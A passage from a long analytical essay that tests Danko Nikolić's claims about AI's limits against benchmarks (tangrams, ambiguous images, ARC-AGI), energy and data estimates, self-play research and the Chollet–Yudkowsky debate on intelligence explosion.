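| January 2016 | They cannot see a car in a few simple shapes | AI trained only on photographs |
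| January 2016 | They cannot see the same shapes as a table with chairs | The AI of the time |
| January 2016 | They need many examples where a child needs one | The AI of the time |
| 2017 | They cannot match biological intelligence | Deep networks with fixed architectures |

None of these predictions has a deadline. The 2016 predictions mention "today's AI", so Nikolić could say they applied only to that year's systems. But he blamed the failures on the lack of a third component, and if he was right about the cause, later T2 systems should fail in the same way.

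### Seeing a car in a few shapes

Large models now train on drawings, icons and diagrams as well as photographs, so the literal prediction doesn't apply to them. It comes closer to applying to CLIP, an OpenAI network that scores how well a caption fits a picture. *TRACE* (2026) tested CLIP on tangrams, which are black silhouettes made from seven flat pieces. In the original game, one person describes a tangram and another picks it out of 12.

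CLIP's first choice was right 17.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8.3 per cent for guessing and about 77 per cent for people. The right tangram was among its top five choices 55.3 per cent of the time, against 41.7 per cent for guessing. CLIP therefore did better than guessing, but its first choices were much less accurate than people's. It was at a disadvantage because *TRACE* used its smallest standard version, many descriptions were metaphors, and it had no record of names the players had already agreed on. But its training images came from the web and can't all have been photographs.

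Models with broader training do better. In *Benchmarking Large and Small MLLMs* (2025), GPT-4o recognised 8 of 12 pictures made of typed characters, while two smaller models recognised one each. In *TangramPuzzle* (2026), Liu, Kuang and colleagues gave models the coordinates of seven tangram pieces and asked which of four silhouettes they formed. Gemini 3 Pro was right 98.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 77.5 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 51.2 per cent. But this tests geometry, and a model could pass without recognising that a silhouette looks like a swan.

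Even strong models have had trouble with simple shapes. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) tested three of them on copying grids of 15 by 15 cells, each black or white. The models got 84 to 91 per cent right when the picture showed the cells as typed symbols, but only 60 to 73 per cent when it showed filled squares. Between 10.7 and 41.8 per cent of the cells were black, so the models may have done no better on the filled squares than an answer that left every cell white, which would have scored between 58 and 89 per cent.

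The prediction about photographs was therefore roughly right for a network like CLIP. But this is weak support for the theory, because more varied training pictures explain the later improvement more simply than an extra traverse does.

### Seeing the same shapes as something else

The closest tests of the table and chairs example use ambiguous pictures such as the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people see as either animal but usually not both at once. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) showed the drawing to several small open models and asked them to list every animal in it.

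A slight rotation was enough to change the models' answer from duck to rabbit. Adding "It's Easter" to the question also made "bunny" much more likely, as it does with people. The hint had almost no effect on pictures that showed only a duck, so the models were not answering from the hint alone. They also tended to name only one animal when a picture was ambiguous. Answers that named more than one animal received only about 10 per cent of the probability for these pictures, compared with at least 98 per cent when the duck and the rabbit stood side by side.

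Because the models' training data might have included text about the duck-rabbit, Takatsuki and colleagues generated 50 new pictures that could be seen as a duck or a rabbit depending on the angle. In 37 to 44 of them, depending on the model, the answer switched at some point as the picture turned.

Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, looked for where a vision-language model selects one reading of an ambiguous picture. For 50 of 69 pictures, features for both readings were active at once in the part that processes the image, and the selection happened later, in the part that produces language. This resembles what Nikolić says anapoiesis does, since context selects one of several interpretations the system already has, although the model does this with fixed weights.

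The claim that this is impossible for AI was therefore wrong, though it may still have been harder for AI than for people in 2025. *SceneGram* (2025) placed the same tangram in different scenes and asked models what it was, a task very close to Nikolić's example. Fewer than 30 per cent of the models' labels matched any label that people had given the same item, and the models often repeated the same few labels. Neither this study nor the work on ambiguous pictures used the strongest models of late 2026.

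### Learning from a few examples

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how little experience a system needs to grasp something new. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* found two figures for the average person on ARC-AGI-2, 60 and 75 per cent, and suggests that easier public puzzles may inflate the higher one.

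Practice may explain part of the machines' success. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 wrote "Green (3)" while solving a puzzle, although nobody had told it that 3 stands for green in these tests. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material. A company can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions. Success after that much practice is less impressive, as it would be for a child.

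ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, is meant to make such practice much less useful. It has 135 small video games, 110 of them hidden from the public and deliberately unlike the public ones. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and acts using a few keys and sometimes a pointer. Nobody explains the rules or even the goal. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught.

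The score depends on the number of moves. If a typical successful person needs $h$ moves for a level and the AI needs $a$, the AI scores

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, with a cap on the credit for beating the person. Taking twice as many moves earns 25 per cent, and taking ten times as many earns 1 per cent. Blind trial and error therefore scores almost nothing.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. Less than six months later, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reported a score of 99.9 per cent. Figures from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, show that the setup makes a large difference to the score.

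| Model | Released or tested in 2026 | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning from move to move and condenses it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

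This gap is some of the best evidence for Nikolić's general idea. The weights are the same in both setups, so the difference comes from temporary knowledge that the model builds during a game and can reuse. A system that loses part of this knowledge plays much worse. But present AI already has this kind of knowledge, so it cannot be what AI is missing.

When the foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public and lists the results for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. People completed 145 of their 342 attempts at these games, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels in its tests.

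Companies do not publish the full design of their best models, so it is hard to tell how many traverses those models have. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system, built on an open model, that scored 75.6 on ARC-AGI-3. It tries a few moves, checks its guess about the rules, and saves confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files, without training any weights on the test games. If this is a T2 system, a T2 system can learn unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people. If the files and the input make it T3, engineers have built a T3 system without stateful gates.

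### Medical diagnosis

Games on a grid are far from ordinary life, so results from medicine are a useful check.

Diagnosis requires the guessing and checking that Nikolić associates with anapoiesis. In June 2025, Microsoft reported a test in which its system MAI-DxO and a group of physicians worked through hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* by asking questions and ordering tests. The system diagnosed 85.5 per cent of cases correctly, and the physicians about 20 per cent. The physicians had no reference materials, so the comparison probably overstates the system's lead. The cases were also simulated, so neither the system nor the physicians had to examine a patient or notice a symptom missing from the record. Even so, the system did very well in a task that depends on applying general knowledge to an unfamiliar case.

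### From "cannot" to "too costly"

Nikolić's claim has changed over the years, though less abruptly than his titles suggest. The 2015 paper says that a T2 system "cannot possibly" reach human intelligence, but allows that one might with "prohibitively large" resources. The title of the 2017 paper says "Cannot Ever". In the abstract of a talk, *Artificial neural networks do not adequately mimic whatever is going on*, Nikolić (2021) says only that the best AI still doesn't mimic the brain well enough to match its intelligence. In a later interview, *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research*, he grants that brute force "works to some degree" but objects that the resources it needs "grow astronomically".

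Cost was thus an exception to the claim in 2015 and has since become the main point. The newer version fits the recent results better, but it gives no figure, whereas the older one did. At 20 watts for every 1.5 kilograms, the T2 brain of 15 million kilograms from his 2015 count would use

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 20 \text{ W} = 200 \text{ megawatts}.$$

Some AI data centres now draw more power than that. The count was wrong, but a decade later companies were willing to pay for a size that looked absurd in 2015, so calling a size "prohibitive" means little without giving a budget and a date.

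### How much data a child needs

The case for a resource limit looks strongest when one compares how many words children and language models learn from. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year. That makes 26 to 91 million by the age of 13. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, this is about 27 trillion words, roughly 300,000 to a million times as many as a child hears by 13.

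There are several problems with this comparison. A child also sees. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \text{ MB} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}.$$

At about four bytes per token, Qwen3's training text comes to $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ bytes, nearly equal to the estimate for the data a child receives through the optic nerve. But estimates of how much the optic nerve carries vary several-fold, and much of what a child sees hardly changes from one second to the next. Blind children also learn to talk, so sight cannot explain most of the difference between the child and the model.

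Evolution is a more serious complication. Nikolić traces every human skill to general knowledge in the genes. On his theory, a model that starts from random weights has to acquire some of the knowledge a child inherits, as well as what the child learns. The model also learns far more than any 13-year-old knows, including many languages and most school and university subjects. A fair comparison would use the amount of text a machine needs to learn only what the child has learned.

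Small models show that the data needed for a narrow task can be greatly reduced. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on roughly a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half, using one consumer graphics card. It solved 44 per cent of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but only 7 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that another small model, also trained from scratch, has since reached 35.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. These networks can only solve puzzles, so their results are weak evidence of how much data general intelligence needs.

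### How much energy a brain needs

A brain that runs at 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 took 30.84 million hours of work by processors rated at 700 watts. That gives

$$30.84 \text{ million h} \times 0.7 \text{ kW} \approx 21.6 \text{ million kWh},$$

or about 6,200 times as much as the brain. The figure leaves out cooling, other equipment and failed experiments, and newer models probably need more. The brain's figure leaves out the rest of the body, which brings the total to about 100 watts and cuts the ratio to roughly 1,200.

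People also have to learn everything again in each generation, while a company trains a model once and copies it. Divided among 6,200 users, the energy used to train Llama would be no more per user than one person's brain uses while growing up. Popular models have many more users.

Running a model can take little energy. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, which would power a brain for 43 seconds. A person who takes five minutes to write the same answer uses more. Long tasks can take much more energy than a single request, because an agent may produce thousands of pages of reasoning.

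ARC-AGI-3 allows a more direct comparison. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of 55 hidden games. Three months later, Frieder ran the open system on a single graphics card for nine hours. If the card drew 600 watts throughout, it used 5.4 kilowatt-hours. A person who spent 20 minutes on each of 55 games would need about 18 hours, and their brain would use 0.37 kilowatt-hours. By this estimate, the machine used about 15 times as much energy as the brain, which is not an astronomical difference. The estimate assumes that the run also covered 55 games and leaves out the energy used to train the model. The system also scored lower than GPT-6 Astra.

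Nikolić's best evidence for astronomical growth comes from training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reports that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the amount of computing used in training. Halving the error therefore takes about a million ($2^{20}$) times as much computing. However, the formula describes one family of methods, and better methods need less computing to reach the same error. A small drop in prediction error can also greatly improve what a model can do.

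### Tests of the newer claim

The brain seems to learn language from much less text than AI does, and it runs on very little power, but a third traverse need not be the reason. Inherited biases could explain much of why it needs less data, and the physical design of neurons could explain much of why it uses so little energy.

Confirming the newer claim would require a network with stateful gates to match the best ungated network's score with far less data or energy, perhaps a hundredth as much, on tasks that neither team chose. No gated network is currently large enough for this comparison.

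An ungated network that learned from no more than 100 million words and matched a 13-year-old's command of language would refute the data part of the claim. To make the energy part testable, Nikolić would first have to name a figure, such as the number of kilowatt-hours above which he would say a human-level system uses too much energy. Profitability would be a poor test, although he suggests in the interview that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may never become sustainably profitable. Profits depend on prices, competition and how much a company invests in its next model, so a firm could lose money on a very efficient machine.

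## Testing the claim that intelligence cannot raise itself

Nikolić's growth limit is that intelligence cannot bootstrap, however many traverses a system has. He applies it to people as well as machines, including the T3 systems he hopes to build. If he is right, no AI could set off an intelligence explosion just by redesigning itself.

Nikolić argues in *AI-Kindergarten* that intelligence requires learning from the environment, and that no system can know in advance what it will learn. He concludes that no new algorithm could boost intelligence "such that no time would need to be invested in learning".

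The conclusion is weaker than his comparison with a perpetual-motion machine suggests, because a machine that needed one afternoon of learning to double its abilities would not violate it. The comparison also fails in one respect, since a learner can draw new conclusions from data it has already used, while an engine cannot reuse its fuel. Whether the limit matters depends on how much a system can gain by reusing data.

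### AI-Kindergarten

If knowledge has to come from the environment, a machine needs some substitute for the millions of years in which evolution shaped human genes. In *Machines that Dream* (2015), Nikolić doubts that engineers could write down the knowledge in those genes, because biologists mostly cannot tell from a change in DNA how an animal's behaviour will change. He also rejects trying random learning rules until some work, because that would take too much computing. He thinks machines could instead acquire the same knowledge by interacting with people, since human behaviour reflects what is in human genes. The machines would store this knowledge in their "machine genes", the learning rules at the bottom of the hierarchy.

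This transfer is the purpose of AI-Kindergarten, which he describes in Sapien Labs' *Raising Robots in AI-Kindergarten*.

1. Robots start with the simplest skills, such as twitching a limb or turning a camera towards light. Drawing an elephant comes much later.
2. Thousands or even millions of people interact with the robots and respond as they naturally would. There are no structured datasets.
3. The robots meet in a virtual playroom and exchange what they have learned from different teachers.
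4. They "sleep" and "dream". Some dreams invent new events to improve the individual robot, and others invent whole lives to improve the machine genes.

The robots go through this cycle many times. Nikolić compares the process to using selective breeding to produce dogs from bacteria.

Developers of language models found another way to get human knowledge into machines. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in trillions of words, most of them written by people. People then give feedback by comparing pairs of answers. A second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the second network scores highly. When OpenAI did this with GPT-3 in 2022, it needed only about 40 contractors. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

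Nikolić was right that machines would get much of their knowledge from people, and that human reactions could teach behaviour nobody knew how to program. But he underestimated how much machines could learn from text. *Machines that Dream* dismisses as science fiction the idea that an AI could develop by downloading what it needs from the internet. Pretraining is quite close to that, and it worked without a playroom or large numbers of teachers. Nikolić could reply that he was talking about AGI, and that text is a poor way to learn to move a body. Still, he expected skills like conversation to need long interaction, and language models learned to converse largely from text.

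The dreams matter for the growth limit because they bring in nothing from outside. Nikolić says AGI cannot be developed without them, since a machine needs heavy computation to integrate what people have taught it. So he accepts that a system can improve by working on what it already has.

### The data-processing inequality

The nearest thing Nikolić has to Carnot's ban on perpetual motion is the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which says that processing data cannot add information about its source. If $X$ is the source, $Y$ the data, and $Z$ anything worked out from $Y$ without further access to $X$, then

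$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

For example, someone tosses a fair coin, and a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time reports the result. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the coin. If a clerk who has not seen the coin copies the report and makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time, the copy is right 82 per cent of the time and carries about 0.32 bits. A better clerk could preserve all 0.53 bits, but even the cleverest clerk could not raise the figure without looking at the coin.

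Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, apply the theorem to self-improving AI. Let $M$ be some unknown mechanism in the world, $D$ the AI's observations, $B$ its background knowledge, and $Y$ whatever it works out from them. Then

$$I(M;Y) \le I(M;D,B).$$

$Y$ could be a successor that the AI designs without making new observations. As Nikolić claims, this successor provably cannot contain more information about the world than the AI's data and background knowledge did, and neither can the successor's successor.

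Zenil and colleagues add that repeating the process does not by itself steer models toward improvement. If a model writes text and its successor learns only to match that text, the best possible successor is an exact copy. Real copies are worse, because each generation learns from a limited sample. In the simplest case, each generation copies the output frequencies it finds in $N$ random samples from the previous one. Diversity can be measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, and each generation multiplies it by $1 - 1/N$ on average. With 100 samples per generation, an average of about 37 per cent of the diversity is left after 100 generations. Researchers call this kind of decay model collapse.

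Some experiments with language models fit the claim that intelligence cannot raise itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models refining their own text routinely stop improving after a few rounds, and often fail to correct a mistake even when someone points to it. The paper attributes this to the models' unreliable judgement of their own work.

But a system may need outside correction indefinitely and still get nearly all its training material from itself. In another simple model from Zenil and colleagues, each generation is a mixture of the previous one and fresh data from outside. If the outside share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the original error eventually disappears, even though the share shrinks towards zero. If the share falls faster, to 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the original error remains for ever.

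### Knowledge from computation

The inequality does not account for the work needed to find out what data imply. The number 8,051 has exactly one pair of prime factors, so the factors add no information to it in the theorem's sense, but a person who wants them still has to calculate. Dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, gives 8,051 = 83 × 97 on the 23rd attempt. The person can now simplify 8,051/9,700 to 83/100, which they could not do before, although they have observed nothing new.

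Mathematics has many such cases. Axioms fix which theorems follow from them, but anyone without unlimited computing power still learns from a proof.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure what a learner with limited computing can gain. Among all programs $P$ that run within a time limit, they take the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

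The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to describe the data $X$ with the program's help. The length of the best program is the data's "epiplexity", or learnable structure. The second term measures what still looks random.

The researchers tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A short rule repeatedly updates every cell based on its own state and its two neighbours' states. They trained networks to predict the row after 48 updates from the starting row. With rule 15, the networks soon predicted everything and had little left to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress because they could find no pattern in the result. With rule 54, they kept improving and learned a lot of structure. All three rules are equally short. Computation can therefore produce something worth learning from a tiny starting point, but it can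 also produce results that are trivial or look random.

### What served as the environment in self-play

In self-play, a system generates its own training material by competing with itself or setting itself problems. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi in 2017 without training on human games. Its environment was the rules of the game, which determined who had won. It started from random play and became stronger than the best existing programs. Finzi and colleagues note that the rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, yet the trained network holds megabytes of information.

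In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues used a program that runs Python code to do the same job outside board games. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of these from the other two. The model also invents the tasks. It gets no reward for inventing a task that it always or never solves. Otherwise its reward is one minus its success rate, so a task it solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75. Two models with 7 billion weights practised only on these tasks, and their average mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Both had already learned from large amounts of human text and code.

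Ordinary tasks are harder to check than code. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), Liu, Belli and colleagues train agents in simulated homes, science laboratories and phone apps. One agent explores, describes something it has managed to do, and saves the resulting state of the simulation. A second agent then has to reach the same state, and gets partial credit for completing some of the steps. On the app tasks, this agent succeeded 59.67 per cent of the time, compared with 62.65 per cent for one trained on tasks written by people. People still had to build the simulators, and preparing the data for the apps alone took their creators five months.

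*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to bootstrapping so far. Two networks start with random weights. One writes short programs, a fixed interpreter runs them, and the other learns to predict their output. The first network earns a reward when the output helps the second continue in the direction of its recent learning. Rewarding difficulty alone would not work, because adding random bytes can make a program's output arbitrarily hard to predict.

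Neither network trained on real-world data, but the second got steadily better at predicting real text, images, speech and music as the researchers used more computing power for self-play. It could also learn simple tasks in context, such as reversing a string. By round 512, the first network had written a program for the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ...). The researchers found no such program among 164 million generated at random.

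| System | What it generates | What checks the result | What it starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Games | The rules | Random weights |
| Absolute Zero | Coding tasks | A program that runs Python | A model trained on human text and code |
| Explorer-Zero | Tasks in simulated homes, laboratories and apps | The state of the simulation | A trained language model |
| Self-Play Pretraining | Short programs | A simple interpreter | Random weights |

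Cowsik and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the claim that intelligence cannot raise itself. People supplied the learning algorithm, the reward and the interpreter, but these are tiny compared with what the network learned, and most of the improvement came from computation. However, the networks were small, with fewer than 25 million weights, and the researchers used some real text and DNA to choose the training settings. They also acknowledge that the method cannot supply facts about a particular world, which have to come from that world. For example, the network could learn that sequences often repeat, but not who lives in Zagreb.

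### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checkers had accepted it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

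The hypothesis had always followed from the usual axioms of mathematics, so the proof added no information in the sense used by the data-processing inequality. Yet nobody had found a proof in 167 years. People also need time to absorb a proof once it is available. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's draft of a readable account was 265 pages long and still left thirteen steps unproved.

A checker like Lean is valuable because it lets a system keep a rare success. If a model finds a valid proof of some lemma in 1 per cent of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts is

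$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

Without a checker, the model would have about three good proofs among 300 and no reliable way to pick them out. Writing 17 million lines of valid Lean probably required running the checker many times, though the checker's messages may have helped more with the details than with the main ideas.

The proof depended on people, so it was not a case of an AI raising itself from nothing. Claude had learned from human mathematics, and the proof builds on Mathlib, a library that people wrote. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Finding one proof does not make a model more intelligent unless the model learns from it. But the proof shows that an AI can gain important new knowledge without new observations of the world.

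Nikolić might answer that Lean is part of the environment. Zenil and colleagues would agree that Lean provides an independent check, which is why they don't treat self-play or theorem proving as counterexamples to their argument. But Lean is a program, and an AI could run a copy of it inside a sealed computer. If that counts as learning from the environment, the growth limit would allow a sealed AI to keep improving at mathematics for as long as it had computing power.

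### Where new observations are still needed

A sealed computer could prove theorems for a thousand years without finding out whether a new drug is safe. Suppose that about half of patients recover when they take the drug. Estimating the recovery rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.01^2} = 2{,}500$$

patients. A better algorithm cannot reduce this number unless it can draw on other relevant evidence. Hospitals could treat all the patients at once, but if doctors need a year to judge whether someone has recovered, the trial takes at least a year. An AI could save time by choosing better drugs to test. It could not make the patients recover sooner just by thinking faster.

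Other goals, such as writing a wise essay or choosing a promising line of research, have no reliable test. A system can use its own judgement instead. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a self-play method that does this, Agent0, which trains on the answers that most of its own attempts agree on.

Majority voting reinforces the answers a model already tends to give. If each of five independent attempts is right 60 per cent of the time, and the wrong ones all give the same answer, the majority is right about 68 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 32 per cent, so training on its answers would make the model worse. A proof checker could have identified the correct answers that were outvoted. Agent0 can also use outside tools, which may catch some of these mistakes. Because voting can reinforce errors, Zenil and colleagues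 warn that when one model supplies the proposals, the targets and the judgement, a rising score may only mean that its outputs have become more consistent with each other. An intelligence explosion across all subjects would require the judgement to improve too.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, who later designed the ARC-AGI tests, argued in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", that intelligence depends on its circumstances. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence. He concluded that improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt does not by itself increase output. He also thought that most human ability lies in books, tools and institutions, so building a superhuman AI takes a civilisation, and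 no single AI could do as much alone.

Chollet's other main argument was that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks. Science is one such system, since discoveries help scientists make more discoveries. He had already claimed in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that scientific progress was roughly linear.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He agreed that a general learner needs some experience of each new problem, but denied that it must need a lot. His example is a rule of Laplace's for predicting a coin. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the rule gives the next toss a chance of heads of

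$$\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}.$$

If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the rule's estimate will probably be close within about a dozen tosses. Someone who knew the figure from the start would have only a brief advantage.

Yudkowsky pointed out that people had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, while AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, surpassed them after three days of playing itself. He also objected to judging what is possible by what the cleverest people can do, since a chimpanzee reasoning the same way about chimpanzees would conclude that nobody will walk on the Moon. He thought intelligent agents often find ways around bottlenecks, and cited the exponential growth of the world economy. He broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, but blamed human bureaucracies.

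The Go example is less general than Yudkowsky makes it, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and cannot do the same for a cell or an economy. Still, his main point is sound. Chollet shows that a mind needs an environment, and it does not follow that growth must be slow. That depends on how much of the work has to wait. If a share $s$ of a project cannot go any faster and the rest goes $k$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

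$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}.$$

Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast, but could run no new physics or biology experiments, might make progress 50 times as fast. By this formula, his guess implies that about 2 per cent of the work would have to wait. If the share were 20 per cent, progress would be only five times as fast. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, from 2011, argues that several possible bottlenecks, including experiments, are unlikely to matter much. Neither side can settle the question from first principles, because $s$ has to be measured.

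### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

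A bottleneck could explain this. If writing code took up 30 per cent of a project's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the project would go only about 1.4 times as fast (1/0.7). The remaining time might be spent waiting for training runs or deciding what to try next.

In an interview on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). The two statements may both be true, since AI's contribution could have grown in between, or could have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. The October report is better evidence because it rests on measurements, though a steady index cannot show how fast the lab would have advanced without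 AI. An experiment that randomly chose which projects received AI help would give a clearer answer.

Either result would be compatible with the growth limit, because the lab keeps adding chips, data and experiments, so its AI is not improving in isolation. The data-processing inequality caps what a sealed system can know about the world, but a model trained on trillions of words may be far below that cap, and a model that can run experiments keeps raising it. The theorem also doesn't involve time, so it doesn't limit how fast a system can learn what its data imply.

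This undermines Nikolić's argument in *AI-Kindergarten* that the limit makes his technology safe. He reasoned that intelligence cannot grow without extensive training, and that people would control everything in that training. But a machine that sets its own tasks and checks its own answers can do a great deal of training that no person has chosen or seen.

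## Comparing what other brain theories say AI must have

Brain researchers disagree about what machines lack. Nikolić wants a fast middle level of adaptation, while Jeff Hawkins wants AI that learns by moving a sensor through the world. Karl Friston explains perception and action by a single quantity, free energy. Anthony Zador thinks animals owe most of their abilities to their genes, and Steven Byrnes and Adam Marblestone emphasise the brain's inborn rewards. Each may have found a part of intelligence, but until they agree on which parts are necessary, none can set a limit that the others would accept.

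### Hawkins: columns that learn by moving

Hawkins bases his Thousand Brains theory on the neocortex, the folded outer sheet that makes up most of the human brain. In the 1970s, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the neocortex consists of many copies of one small circuit, the cortical column. Hawkins estimates that a person has about 150,000 of these columns. In his theory, every column learns models of whole objects, although each gets input from only a small patch of skin or retina. In the usual account of vision, early brain areas detect edges and later ones assemble them into objects.

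A column can do this because its sensor moves. The column stores an object as a set of features at locations in a reference frame, a coordinate system attached to the object, so a mug's handle stays in the same place relative to its rim however the mug is lying. To recognise something, the column keeps a list of hypotheses, each consisting of an object, its orientation and a location on it.

1. A finger touches a smooth curved wall, which fits both a mug and a soup can.
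2. The finger moves five centimetres to the left. Each hypothesis now implies a new location, and so a prediction. If the object is a mug the finger should meet the handle, and if it is a can it should meet more wall.
3. The finger meets a handle. The mug gains evidence and the can loses it.

Columns also combine their hypotheses by voting. A column for one finger sends its hypotheses to a column for another, shifted by the distance between the fingers. The two support each other only if they agree both that the object is a mug and where it is. Someone using a whole hand can therefore recognise an object in one grasp, when a single finger would need several touches.

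The neuroscience behind this is disputed. Horton and Adams (2005) called the column "a structure without a function" in the title of a review, because they could find no function that columns serve across species and brain areas. Hawkins also supposes that every column contains something like grid cells, which track an animal's location. Researchers discovered grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, beside the hippocampus, and the idea that the whole neocortex has an equivalent is still a conjecture.

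In *For truly intelligent AI, we need to mimic the brain’s sensorimotor principles*, a late 2024 essay in Fast Company Middle East, Hawkins writes that "we cannot create truly intelligent AI using deep learning," the training of neural networks with many layers. His two main reasons are that a language model cannot observe the world to check whether its training text is true, and that it cannot discover new knowledge. For example, he says a model trained on every scientific paper ever written could not tell us whether there is life on Mars.

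Both reasons concern access to the world, and a person who never left the library would face the same limits in studying Mars. They apply to a model that only reads, but not to deep learning in general, since engineers also use deep networks to control robots and to run programs and read the results. The second reason is also too broad as Hawkins states it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, is new knowledge that did not require exploring the physical world.

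This is a design limit, but the phrase "truly intelligent" makes it hard to test. Hawkins adds that one should judge what an AI can do by examining its inputs and internal model, not its outputs. By that rule, no AI achievement could count as evidence against his claim. He does expect deep learning to stay useful for language, where he thinks a specialised machine can outperform people, much as a calculator does at arithmetic.

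### What Monty can do

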